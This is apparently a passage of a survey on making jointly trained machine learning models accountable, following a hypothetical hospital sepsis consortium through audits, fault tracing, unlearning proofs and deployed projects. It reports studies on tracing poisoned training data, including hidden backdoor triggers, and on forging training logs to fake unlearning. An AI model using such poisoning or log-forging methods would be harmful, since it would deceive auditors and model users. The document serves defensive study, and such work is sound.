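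Even a full exclave would fail if an attacker changed its memory rather than just reading it. Guo and colleagues also assume that no participant will physically extract the signing key, because doing so is expensive and takes expertise. As with other trusted hardware, a regulator would still have to ask who had access to the machines.

Exclaves don't hide the hospitals' updates from the company, because the company can read the memory of its own aggregation exclave. Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation to hide them. The hospitals would then keep their updates private and still have a record of what each hospital did. Limiting the size of updates would also matter less, because an approved training program would have produced every update.

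Allen and colleagues suggest a simpler method: the hospitals send their encrypted records to a single trusted execution environment, which trains the model centrally. This avoids the communication overhead of federated learning and often produces a more accurate model, and an attestation can record which hospitals contributed. But it relies on the hardware to keep the records confidential. A side channel could expose patients from all five hospitals, whereas in VerifiableFL it would show a hospital only its own records.

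### Correct calculations on false records

Like a single developer's proof of training, these methods would not detect wrong diagnoses that a hospital had entered before training began. Guo and colleagues say their system isn't meant to detect data poisoned before training, and George and colleagues say their proofs don't show that the committed data are genuine or representative.

It is just as hard to prove that a dataset is complete. VerifiableFL would detect if a hospital removed patients between rounds, but not if the hospital left them out before its first commitment. Similarly, a record of the cleaning step shows that the agreed program ran on the data, but the program may have missed a name in a doctor's handwritten note.

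If a hospital registers its commitments when it joins, as George and colleagues suggest, it at least has to choose its data before it knows how training will go. Signing each record at its source is a stronger safeguard. If the laboratory signs a blood result when it measures it, the hospital's research department can't later change the value without invalidating the signature. The training program could check the signatures and reject any record that fails.

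If the hospital owns the laboratory and controls its keys, it can sign false results as easily as true ones, so the signature is not independent evidence. An outside laboratory has less reason to sign false results. Signatures also don't reveal missing records, because each one covers only its own result. A laboratory could number its results in sequence before signing them, so that a gap in the numbers would show that a result was missing.

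Few hospital systems sign individual records today. Allen and colleagues describe a way around this for records that patients can see online. A patient logs in to the hospital's website through a tool called an oracle, which passes the record on with a proof that it came from that site. The hospital doesn't have to change its systems or even know about the transfer. This stops patients from inventing records, but it doesn't show that the website's records are correct. The method would also be slow for collecting the tens of thousands of blood results that five hospitals already hold.

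Neither a signature nor an oracle shows that a hospital collected the records lawfully. A laboratory can truthfully sign a blood result even if the patient refused to let anyone use it for research. The hospital could sign a separate statement that it had a legal basis for using every record on its committed list. The regulator would still have to trust the hospital, but would know whom to hold responsible if the statement were false.

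## How can a fault be traced, or one institution's data withdrawn, after joint training?

Suppose that a year after the sepsis model's release, doctors notice that it often misses sepsis in dialysis patients. One of the five hospitals may have coded those patients' diagnoses wrongly, or training may have gone wrong. Or the model may be sound, but the hospitals that bought it may be giving it lactate values in the wrong unit. Signed records of each training step can rule out some of these causes, but they don't show whether a diagnosis was right. Outsiders aren't allowed to open a hospital's records to check the diagnoses, and a year later nobody can be sure that the records a hospital produces are the ones it trained on.

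In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) present Arc, a system that ties each prediction to the model and data behind it. Arc uses secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead of federated learning. The hospitals split their records into random-looking shares and send them to a few servers, which different organisations run. The process has three phases:

1. **Training.** Each hospital commits to its records, and the servers check that the shares match the commitment. They train the model using random numbers that they draw jointly, so nobody can choose a harmful order for the records. They then commit to the model and sign the whole list of commitments. Each hospital checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs too.
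2. **Prediction.** A doctor submits a patient's blood results and the company submits the model, again as shares. The servers check the model against its commitment and compute the answer. The doctor gets a receipt, which contains the commitments and signatures from training and new ones for the blood results and the answer.
3. **Audit.** The doctor hands in the receipt, the blood results and the answer. The company enters the model again and the hospitals enter their records again. The servers check every signature and compare every input with its commitment. Only then do they run the audit, whose result goes to the doctor.

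If a hospital submits altered records, the comparison fails and the servers learn which hospital was responsible. They can also identify anyone who sabotages the audit by quitting partway. A doctor can request an audit only of an answer the system actually gave, so nobody can use invented answers to probe the hospitals' data. Each phase needs at least one honest server, and the faster protocols need an honest majority.

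Cerebro, an earlier system, also had participants commit to their data and resubmit it for an audit. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) points out that Cerebro makes it hard to hold anyone accountable when a participant says it has lost the data. Arc has much the same problem, because it can identify a hospital that failed to produce its records but can't tell whether the hospital is hiding them or had to delete them by law.

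### Comparing old and new data

The servers need a quick way to compare shares with a commitment. Arc treats a list of numbers as a formula. If a hospital's records were just 3, 5 and 2, the formula would be

g(B) = 3B + 5B² + 2B³

and the hospital would commit to that. At the audit, the servers pick a random B, say 2, and compute g(2) = 6 + 20 + 16 = 42 from their shares. The hospital then proves that the formula it committed to also gives 42. If it had changed the 5 to a 4, the servers would have got 38. As in sumcheck, a random B from an enormous range almost certainly exposes a change. The hospital also adds a random mask, so that the result reveals nothing about the records.

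This is fast because each server can do nearly all of the arithmetic alone, whereas recomputing a hash under MPC takes many rounds of messages. Cerebro used another older method, which commits to every number separately. The table compares the three methods on a fast local network, with protection against a cheating server. Lycklama and colleagues estimated the training times from short runs.

| Model | Private training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
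|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 14.7 minutes | 14 seconds | 16.8 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Image network, 3.9 million parameters | 5.3 days | 13 minutes | 19 hours | 1.3 weeks |
| BERT language model, 85 million parameters | 4.2 weeks | 29 minutes | 2.9 days | 38 weeks |

Lycklama and colleagues describe their method, Arc, as up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more compact than the alternatives. Arc is more compact only than separate commitments, which need 11 gigabytes for BERT, while Arc's receipt is 720 bytes. A receipt based on hashes is 608 bytes.

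The private training is the larger burden. Over a slow connection, training takes 2.1 days for the logistic regression and nearly a year for the image network. A consortium would probably have to put the servers close together, even if different organisations run them. Arc also adds between a few seconds and a few minutes to each prediction.

### What an audit can ask

Arc's audits cover several questions about a single answer:

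- **Is it stable?** The servers make small random changes to the blood results and test whether the answer stays the same.
- **Is it fair?** They do the same with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different insurer.
- **What drove it?** They fit a simple linear model to the answers for similar inputs, which shows how much each blood value contributed.
- **Which records drove it?** They score training records by their influence on the answer.
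- **Which hospital drove it?** They remove one hospital's influence from the model and see whether the answer changes.

Asking the third question can be enough to rule out the five hospitals as the source of the fault. If the model's answer came from an impossible lactate value, the fault is probably in the buyer's unit conversion.

For individual records, Arc uses Shapley values, which measure what a record adds on average over every order in which the records could arrive. Suppose the sepsis model wrongly cleared a dialysis patient, and the three most similar training records, from most to least similar, are hospital A's, labelled "no sepsis", B's, labelled "sepsis", and C's, labelled "no sepsis". Arc replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar record that has arrived so far. Over the six possible orders, A's record accounts for 5/6 of the wrong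 answer, C's for 1/3 and B's for −1/6, which add up to 1. Arc has a formula that gives these values without trying every order. Because the values describe the nearest-neighbour method, they only approximate what influenced the sepsis model itself.

Scores for single records can also reveal who was in the training data, so a consortium may prefer to score whole hospitals. Arc does this with a method from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* by Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022). The servers briefly train the model to forget one hospital's records. If the model then becomes less likely to give the wrong answer, those records probably contributed to it.

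This can fail when two hospitals make the same mistake. If A and B both miscoded dialysis patients, removing either hospital's records leaves the error in place because the model still learns it from the other's, so neither appears responsible. Retraining the model from scratch without each hospital in turn has the same weakness.

### How reliable is an accusation?

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the direction in which each record pushed the model. At several points in training, it stores a compressed gradient for every record. When somebody reports a wrong answer, it computes the gradient that would make that answer more likely and scores each record by the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Records that pushed the model more directly towards the wrong answer score higher. A hospital's score is the average of its highest-scoring records, 32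 of them in the main image tests. Copies of a bad record at another hospital don't lower the score. The hospitals don't have to keep their records for a later trace, because the gradients are already stored.

Rose and colleagues divided an image dataset among ten owners and made one to four of them dishonest. They set the accusation threshold so that about 0.1% of honest owners would exceed it. The table gives the share of dishonest owners each method caught.

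| Poisoned data | Removal, one dishonest owner | UTrace, one dishonest owner | Removal, four | UTrace, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a visible trigger and wrong labels | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 92% | 72% | 2% | 24% |
| Subtle changes aimed at one image, labels correct | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Subtle changes that plant a hidden trigger, labels correct | 79% | 35% | 9% | 0.2% |

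In the second row, which is closest to the sepsis case, UTrace misses more than a quarter of dishonest owners acting alone. It is better at ranking owners, and in the same test it nearly always ranked the dishonest owner first, even when the score was too low to flag that owner. The removal method did well in the first row partly because it flagged owners too readily, including 2.5% of honest owners when one was dishonest.

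Tracing a fault under secure multi-party computation (MPC) took about three minutes on a fast network and six hours on a slow one, after 57 days of preparation during training. The removal method needed 114 days.

These tests involved deliberate sabotage, and an accidental coding error may leave a different pattern. UTrace also assumes that most owners are honest and that whoever reports a wrong answer isn't trying to frame someone. Arc's receipts would stop a client from reporting an answer it never received, but a client could still invent a patient and get a genuine receipt for the answer.

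### From influence to blame

Even a low false positive rate can lead to false accusations against hospitals if the consortium traces every mistake. Suppose buyers report 1,000 missed cases, none caused by bad data, and the system scores all five hospitals for each case. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per score, it would make about five false accusations. Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners.

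A correct trace doesn't establish fault either. If one hospital treats most of the dialysis patients, its records will have the most influence on answers about them, even if every diagnosis is right. The fault may lie with the company for choosing a model too simple to use those records well. A consortium's contract would be safer if it treated a high influence score as grounds for an inspection and based penalties only on what the inspection finds.

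The inspection may not need to expose the records. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit in which the data's owner runs the trained model on its own images and sends the auditor only statistics from four of the model's internal blocks. The auditor uses these to rank the images by how likely their labels are to be wrong. A randomly chosen wrong label ranked above a correct one about 96% of the time. The figure was only 65% with statistics from the model's final layer alone, because by the end of training the model had fitted the wrong labels too. Attempts to reconstruct the images from the statistics mostly failed. A hospital under suspicion could still send false statistics, so the auditor would want proof or attestation that the statistics came from the committed records.

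Shapley values add up to the total, so they can be used to divide a payment completely, but they depend on which patients are in the test. A hospital that contributes the only dialysis records would earn almost nothing if the test included few dialysis patients, even though its data may be the hardest to replace. Agreeing on the test patients before anyone sees the scores would at least prevent consortium members from arguing for whichever test pays them the most.

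### Taking data out again

A hospital may leave the consortium, a patient may withdraw consent, or a data protection authority may order erasure or retraining. The first step is to find out how the data was used. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that keeps a cryptographic record for each person. For a participant in a study of attention deficit disorder, the record shows whether the developer used her data for training or testing, and which pass through the data last included it. She can check these entries against a public commitment without anyone revealing her brain scans.

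Deleting the record from the dataset doesn't remove its influence from the model. Machine unlearning aims to remove that influence, either exactly or approximately. Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the record. For a small sepsis model this takes minutes, provided the other hospitals still have their data and agree to take part. For larger models, SISA reduces the work by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. The models' outputs are combined to make a prediction, and a withdrawal requires retraining only one model.

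Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights. One method subtracts the updates that the record caused, but this only approximates training without the record. The earlier model with one weight predicts w × x, starts at w = 1 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Maria's record (x = 2, correct answer 3) moves the weight from 1 to 1.4. The next patient's record (x = 1, correct answer 2) then moves it to 1.52. Subtracting Maria's update of 0.4 leaves 1.12, but training without her record would have given 1.2. The results differ because the second update started from a weight that her record had already changed.

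### Why the final weights can't confirm removal

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that comparing a model's weights with those of a model that never used a record cannot verify that the record was unlearned. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. If Maria's record has a slope of −4 and the other record in her batch has −2, the average is −3. Records from two other patients, with slopes of −5 and −1, also average −3, so they would move the weight by the same amount.

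A company could therefore leave the model as it is and write a new training log, with substitutes in every batch that contained Maria's record. Thudi and colleagues found such substitutes for standard models and datasets, with errors small enough for an auditor to mistake for rounding. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the weights. A company can only show that it ran a suitable procedure, using evidence that others can check.

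The weights may still reveal something about Maria even if the same weights can arise without her record. The company picked the substitutes because they reproduce her record's effect, and it needed her record to find them.

Outside tests can still expose bad procedures. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, train a model on a random half of a set of candidate batches, unlearn that half, and try to guess from the finished model which batches were in it. If unlearning worked, their guesses will be little better than chance. They convert the number of correct guesses into a lower limit on ε, which here measures how far the unlearned model can differ from one that never used the data. Two methods with mathematical guarantees had very small limits. Common shortcuts, such as further training on the remaining data, often had limits above 50, which amounts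 to no guarantee. The audit requires many rounds of training and unlearning, so it tests a method and doesn't show that a company applied it to Maria's record.

### Proving the removal

To prove that it has removed a record, the company can retrain without it and give a zero-knowledge proof of training. The proof must also show that the withdrawn record is the only change to the dataset. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hidden list of bits, one per record. Every calculation uses the record combined with its bit, so changing Maria's bit from 1 to 0 removes her record from all of them. The committed dataset stays the same, and the proof doesn't reveal which records the company removed or how many. With a separate bit for each value in a record, the method can also remove a single blood value from many records.

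A company that picks its own batches can still use the substitution trick when it retrains, and Wang and colleagues say that earlier proofs of unlearning didn't prevent this. They have the company draw batches with random numbers that anyone can verify. Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of Maria's record, perhaps because a second hospital also treated her. So the company also has to prove how similar the remaining records' effects are to those of her record, and the system flags suspicious ones. Somebody then has to decide whether a flagged record is a copy or just comes from a similar patient.

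A proof about the new model doesn't remove existing copies of the old one. Hospitals that bought the sepsis model may have tuned it on their own patients, and those versions still reflect the withdrawn data. *ZK-APEX* (2025) lets each client prove that it carried out an approximate removal on its own version without showing that version to the provider. However, a client could still keep an unaltered backup.

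### Models with removable parts

Withdrawing an institution's data is much easier if its contribution sits in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, builds language models this way. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, with several parallel sub-networks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Developers usually train the experts and router of a mixture-of-experts model together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts with a copy of a public model and trains one new expert on its own data, next to a frozen public expert. Because every owner uses the same frozen expert, the new experts work together later without joint training. Each owner also produces its expert's row in the router. A developer merges the experts by stacking their rows and can later withdraw a dataset by deleting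 its expert and row.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with public web text and three datasets that stood in for private data: mathematics, code and educational text. They report an average over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with a tuned router | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
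| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

A model trained with the data kept apart scores 3.7 points lower on average than one trained on all of it, and almost 10 points lower on code. In a larger version with seven private datasets, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected other tasks.

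Tuning the router slightly weakens the guarantee of complete removal. The tuning uses only public text, but a classifier trained on the private data selects that text, and the tuning adjusts all the router's rows together. After a withdrawal, the remaining rows could still be slightly influenced by the deleted data. An owner who wants strict removal could insist on the untuned version, which scores 1.1 points lower, or on retuning the router after each withdrawal.

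A removable part of a model can still reveal its training data while it is in use. Given the first 32 tokens of a document from the mathematics set, the mathematics expert's model reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 1.6% of documents. The merged model did so for 0.7%, and a model not trained on the set did so for 0.1%. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

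A hospital could leave such a model without the others having to retrain. If one patient withdrew her data, only her hospital would have to retrain its expert. An auditor could also help trace a fault by switching off one expert at a time to see whether the fault disappears, but it might persist if two hospitals' experts had the same error.

The later *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps FlexOlmo's structure but replaces full experts with much smaller low-rank ones, which reduces the resources needed to take part. *EMO* (2026) argues that assigning experts to predefined domains limits the whole model's performance, and instead lets experts specialise during training. That may recover some of the lost accuracy, but an expert can then learn from every hospital's data, so deleting it wouldn't withdraw any one hospital's data.

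## How do working consortia keep joint training accountable?

Institutions that train models together rarely use the proofs and signed training records that researchers have designed for them. Joint training itself is still rare outside research. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 612 medical studies of federated learning, of which only 5.2% concerned use in clinical practice.

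*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 people who work on joint training between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. Ten came from companies that provide the software platforms, seven were researchers, and only four came from organisations that own the data. The paper compares the problems they raised with those in the 200 most-cited papers on the subject.

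Every interviewee described partners who already had a relationship and had signed contracts. The contracts set out the training procedure, the data each partner should supply, who may use the model, and the penalties for breaking the rules. Every deployment also had one trusted coordinator, usually a leading member of the consortium, which signed up the others, combined the updates and monitored the training.

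Several common research assumptions did not match what the interviewees described:

| Assumption in research | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Partners may be strangers who attack the model | Partners know one another and can sue |
| Sending updates back and forth is a major bottleneck | Few mentioned it |
| Differences between partners' data call for cleverer algorithms | Many worried more about partners who supply less data than the rest |
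| A formula should measure each partner's contribution and set its reward | Partners of similar size contribute about equally and all get the model |
| Methods designed for millions of phones also suit a few institutions | The problems are mostly different |

Interviewees asked for more basic things, such as common data formats, agreed ways to evaluate a joint model, and simple tools that one enthusiast could show to a manager. They also wanted to know whether a given set-up satisfies privacy law. Some researchers wanted a guarantee that a partner could leave and have its influence removed from the model, which FlexOlmo's removable experts offer.

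The sample is mostly American. It probably also overstates how well trust works, because organisations that could not agree on a coordinator would have had no deployment to describe.

### Checking permission in every round

Contracts and ethics approvals have expiry dates, but training software usually doesn't enforce them. Suppose one hospital's approval for the sepsis study runs out after round 60. Its server still has a valid login, so it keeps training. Even though no record leaves the hospital, rounds 61 to 100 use patients' data without permission, which could invalidate the whole study.

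Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, present FLA3, a platform that prevents this. They compared American, European, Indian and West African rules and found the same demands in all of them: known institutions, approval for each study, limited roles, expiry dates and an audit trail. FLA3 turns these into three functions:

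- **Authentication.** Each hospital's server identifies itself with a certificate issued to the institution.
- **Authorisation.** Before the central server lets a hospital do anything, it consults a program that applies machine-readable rules. The rules are in XACML, a standard language for access policies.
- **Accounting.** The program logs every decision with the facts behind it, and signs the entry if the operator has set up a signing key.

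A request names a hospital, an action, a study and a time. The program permits it only if

(the study has not expired) AND (the hospital is a current member of the study) AND (the hospital's role allows the action)

A participant may train and evaluate the model, while an observer may only evaluate it. The server checks permissions again before it combines the updates in each round, so in round 61 it would leave out the hospital whose approval had lapsed. If a fact is missing, the program denies the request. Zhang and colleagues tested the program on 47 requests, including 19 designed to get around the rules with missing, duplicate or malformed entries, and it decided all 47 correctly.

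Researchers then installed the FLA3 platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. All five belong to BloodCounts!, a consortium that studies routine blood counts. The installation tested whether FLA3 works behind hospital firewalls and under different national rules. The institutions have not yet trained a model together from start to finish on live data, because they are still waiting for approvals.

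The accuracy results come from a separate simulation, in which models were trained to detect iron deficiency from 54,446 blood samples. The samples came from 35,315 people at 25 centres in INTERVAL, a trial of English blood donors. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a random deficient sample above a random normal one. This averaged 0.845 when each centre trained alone and 0.872 when they trained jointly, the same as for a model trained on the pooled data. Joint training helped 24 of the 25 centres.

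The simulation supports joint training but is weak evidence about access control. FLA3's rules only determine which centres take part, so if every centre has permission, the training is the same as it would be without the rules.

FLA3's log also omits most of what the regulator would want to know about the sepsis model. It can show that a hospital had permission to train in round 40, but not which records the hospital used or whether its update was honest. Zhang and colleagues say that harmful updates from authorised participants need other defences. They also wrote the rules by hand from the regulations, so the system would enforce any mistake in them.

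Signing log entries, like signing blood results, doesn't reveal whether any are missing. In the sepsis case, the company would run the server that signs the log. Each hospital could guard against missing entries by keeping its own copy of every decision about it.

Even these basic controls are unusual. According to Zhang and colleagues, 87 of the 89 methods reviewed in *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (2024) had no way to authenticate the participating machines. They also cite a 2025 scoping review by Eden and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which found that only 7 of 39 papers examined mechanisms for governing federated learning, and none gave practical guidance on setting them up.

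### What should a hospital's own log contain?

Süwer and colleagues designed their platform, FL-Net, around five requirements for medical research. They judged that none of 14 existing platforms met all five. Two of the requirements concern accountability. Hospitals need privacy and security controls on everything they send out, and an auditor must be able to check those controls. The auditor must also be able to trace which hospitals took part, what they approved, which software versions they ran and which model came out.

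In FL-Net, each hospital logs every change to its patient data, every query and every training run, along with the patients and software versions involved. If a patient withdrew consent, the hospital could look up which runs had used their record. The central platform keeps the training request and the number of patients each hospital approved, with a random label in place of the hospital's name. A regulator starting from the finished model would therefore need the hospitals' logs to find out whose records were used to train it.

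Disclosure control starts before training, when a researcher asks how many suitable patients each hospital has. Even a count can reveal a patient's diagnosis. A researcher could ask for the number of sepsis patients, then repeat the query with an extra condition that excludes only a patient named Maria. If the count drops by one, she had sepsis.

FL-Net reports any count below 100 as zero, unless the hospital sets a different limit. It rounds a larger count c up to

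p = m × ⌈c/m⌉,  where m = 10^(⌊log₁₀ c⌋ − 1)

It rounds the count up to two significant digits. For 412 patients, m is 10 and the researcher sees 420. Without Maria, the count would be 411 and the researcher would still see 420.

This rounding hides most single patients but not all. If the true count were 411 with Maria and 410 without her, the researcher would see 420 and then 410. Someone could still find her by adjusting the query until the count reached such a boundary. Hospitals can therefore limit how often a researcher may query, and a long series of nearly identical queries would be visible in the log. Süwer and colleagues decided against adding random noise to the counts because an attacker can often cancel it out by repeating the query, and the methods that prevent this are complex.

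Once a researcher has found enough patients, each hospital sees which variables and programs the project would use, and can refuse to take part or leave out individual patients. By default, training needs at least three hospitals, and the programs run without internet access. One randomly chosen hospital hosts the program that combines the updates, so that hospital's machine would have to handle them in readable form, but the company that ran the platform would not.

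Süwer and colleagues tested FL-Net on public data, with up to 50 simulated clinics on one shared server. Ten hospitals in nine countries are now installing it. The tests can't show whether busy hospital staff will read the requests carefully or ever look at the logs.

### Whose code may run on the records?

In joint training, a hospital runs someone else's program on its patients' records. Having each hospital review the program separately duplicates work and produces inconsistent conclusions, but a central reviewer becomes a bottleneck, and a single mistake by that reviewer affects every hospital.

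*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) recommends a compromise in which a program's publisher and any number of reviewers sign it, a shared hub distributes it with the signatures, and each institution decides whose signatures it trusts. One hospital might accept any program that the regulator's laboratory had signed, while another might also want a signature from a university it works with.

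Their recommendations draw on five projects in American national laboratories, industry and health research. In the most sensitive one, three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) train language models together. They tested the system on public scientific papers, then moved it to classified machines and used it on proprietary data. The laboratories share only the model's weights with each other, and they review the risk before releasing anything.

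Kotevska and colleagues organise the controls for such projects around who can connect, what can leave a site and where programs can run. For the most sensitive work, controls on where programs run can include trusted hardware and attestation. They also ask a consortium to write down which attacks it expects and why it chose each protection, and to check whether a model or its test results are safe to release.

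They admit that nobody has validated methods for measuring how much information such large models leak when several sites train them, or for tracing a leaked model to the participant responsible. TraMark, one candidate for tracing leaked models, hides a different watermark in each participant's copy. So far it has been demonstrated with ten participants and a small image dataset. It could also interfere with audits that compare model hashes, because the coordinator would be sending each hospital a different model, which is also a sign of misconduct.

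### Drug companies and banks

Drug companies have more reason than hospitals to distrust one another, because they compete. Nine of them take part in joint projects through the *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, for which the company Apheris supplies the software and organises the contracts. Five members used more than 20,000 confidential structures to fine-tune OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them.

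Each company trained inside its own systems and decided which computations could use its data. Contracts separate the intellectual property that members brought from what they produced together, and the participating companies own the finished weights. Apheris also says that simulated attacks confirmed that the models don't leak sensitive information, but it doesn't say who carried out the attacks or which ones they tried.

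According to Apheris, the joint model beat the best public model by 10 and 11 percentage points on two measures of accuracy. The 1,056 test structures came from the same five companies and are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

An earlier project, MELLODDY, trained a model on data from ten drug companies. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the data included over 2.6 billion measurements and describes the gains as modest. The companies kept their molecules and test results secret from one another. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that they also had to hide which of their molecules resembled another company's. This secrecy makes it harder to check whether one company's test cases are close copies of another's training data. Zhang and colleagues count MELLODDY among the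 projects that enforced their rules through organisational measures instead of continuous software checks.

The sepsis company's position is closer to Eli Lilly's. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which Lilly lets other companies use some of its models and trains those models on the companies' data in return. Lilly therefore has a commercial interest in the models it improves, unlike a coordinator that only provides a service.

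Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reports that in a trial with 13 banks, a jointly trained model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. The trial's ten million transactions were all artificial, so it didn't test how the banks would protect real customers or what would happen if one of them broke the rules. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

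The banks send only their training results to a central server that Swift manages, according to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* adds that the design includes secure aggregation and keeps each bank's data encrypted throughout. These measures protect the banks' secrets, but secure aggregation alone can't show that a bank trained honestly.

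The table compares the five main cases. "Not stated" means the project's description doesn't mention the matter, though the project may still have logs or checks.

| Project | Progress so far | Who can see what | What the project logs | Agreements and approvals | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodCounts! with FLA3 | Installed at five institutions; full joint training awaits approval | Records stay at each site; the coordinator receives updates | Every decision about permission | Approval for each study, which the software enforces | Training: not stated; the code is public |
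| FL-Net | Tested on public data; ten hospitals are installing it | The platform sees rounded counts; one hospital's machine combines the updates | Queries, data changes and training runs, down to the patient | Each hospital approves each run | Auditors can review the programs |
| Three US weapons laboratories | In use on proprietary data | Only weights leave a laboratory | Not stated | Reviews before release | Not stated |
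| AISB | First model finished; a second in training | Structures stay with their owners; participants receive the model | Not stated | Contracts on ownership; owners control use of their data | Attack tests; tester not stated |
| Swift | Trial on artificial data | Swift's server combines the banks' results | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Why is there so little proof?

These cases suggest that accountability in practice rests mainly on contracts, access control and logs. The projects use cryptography mostly to identify participants, sign records and keep data secret. None of the five descriptions includes a cryptographic proof that a participant trained as agreed.

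One platform provider told Kuo and colleagues that its collaborations didn't require privacy-enhancing technologies. It instead reassured partners with accreditations, a specialist in governance and regulation, and a clear explanation that no data would leave their systems.

Others find the technology too computationally demanding or too awkward. Two platform providers looked into homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but it needs too much computing power to consider for training. A cryptographer in finance said that outside partners wanted to deal only with the coordinator, which makes secure computation harder to arrange because many protocols need the parties to exchange messages with one another. At some hospitals, IT departments refused to give a project's developers administrator access even to set up the network, so getting them to install special processors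 would probably be harder.

Many projects also stall before anyone could use a proof of training. Kotevska and colleagues report that contracts and approvals often take longer than anything else in regulated fields, and that projects usually fail because people and organisations don't coordinate. A consortium also has to agree on what its data columns mean before a proof is much use, and one of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets.

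Another interviewee in finance, however, thought partners would eventually stop wanting to trust a single party. Kuo and colleagues list cryptographic methods as a possible solution for partners who don't trust one another.

A contract deters misconduct only if the chance of discovery is high enough. Suppose a hospital could save £20,000 in staff time by skipping the step that removes patients' names, and the contractual penalty is £500,000. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the chance of discovery is above 20,000/500,000, or 4%. A signed record of each step, as in VerifiableFL, would reveal the omission, but FLA3's log would not, because the hospital had permission to train.

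The sepsis consortium could therefore require such records in its contract, at least for the steps that are easy to record and tempting to skip. The regulator isn't a party to that contract, so the contract would also need a clause letting the regulator see the records and inspect a hospital when they don't match.

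## How does a user know that the certified model is the one in use?

Suppose the sepsis model has passed its audit and another hospital starts using it. The regulator's certificate identifies the model by a commitment to its weights. If the company sends the hospital the model file, the hospital can check the file against the certificate. If the company instead keeps the file and answers queries over the internet, the hospital sees only risk scores and can't make that check. The company could then swap in a different model, and Anthropic points out that a routing service or an attacker could too.

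### When the user holds the file

The hospital can hash the file and compare the result with a hash in the certificate, which takes seconds for a small model. It has to get that hash from the certifier, because anyone who could replace the file on a download page could also replace a hash posted next to it. The certifier's signature on the hash shows who published it. If the certificate contains a hiding commitment instead, the company also has to give the hospital the random number used to create it.

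The certifier should hash the whole package, including the unit conversions and the alarm setting, and not just the weights. The sepsis model produces a risk between 0 and 1, and a separate setting determines how high the risk must be to raise an alarm. If somebody raises that setting from 0.3 to 0.5, the hospital will miss more cases, but a hash of the weights alone will still match the certificate.

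### A proof with every answer

For a model that the company hosts, each answer can come with a zero-knowledge proof that y = f(x; θ), meaning that the model with the committed weights θ gives the answer y for the hospital's input x. The hospital's software checks that the commitment matches the one in the certificate, that x is the set of blood results it sent, and that the proof is valid. This is already practical for small models, as South and colleagues proved single answers from a small model in under a second.

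Proving takes much longer for language models, partly because they write one token at a time. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. But a provider can wait until the reply is complete, run all of it through the model in one pass, and prove that each token was the right choice given the ones before it. Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, and Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

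Proving which model answered a request is getting much faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds. The comparison is rough, because FlashProve checks only one token per request by default. The nine seconds is also an average over a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes to prove.

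The setup is a smaller burden. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A service with a million requests a day would have to repeat it about every 16 days.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster but weaker check. The provider commits to every intermediate value but reveals only those on a sampled path through the network, so the check misses false values off that path.

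| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
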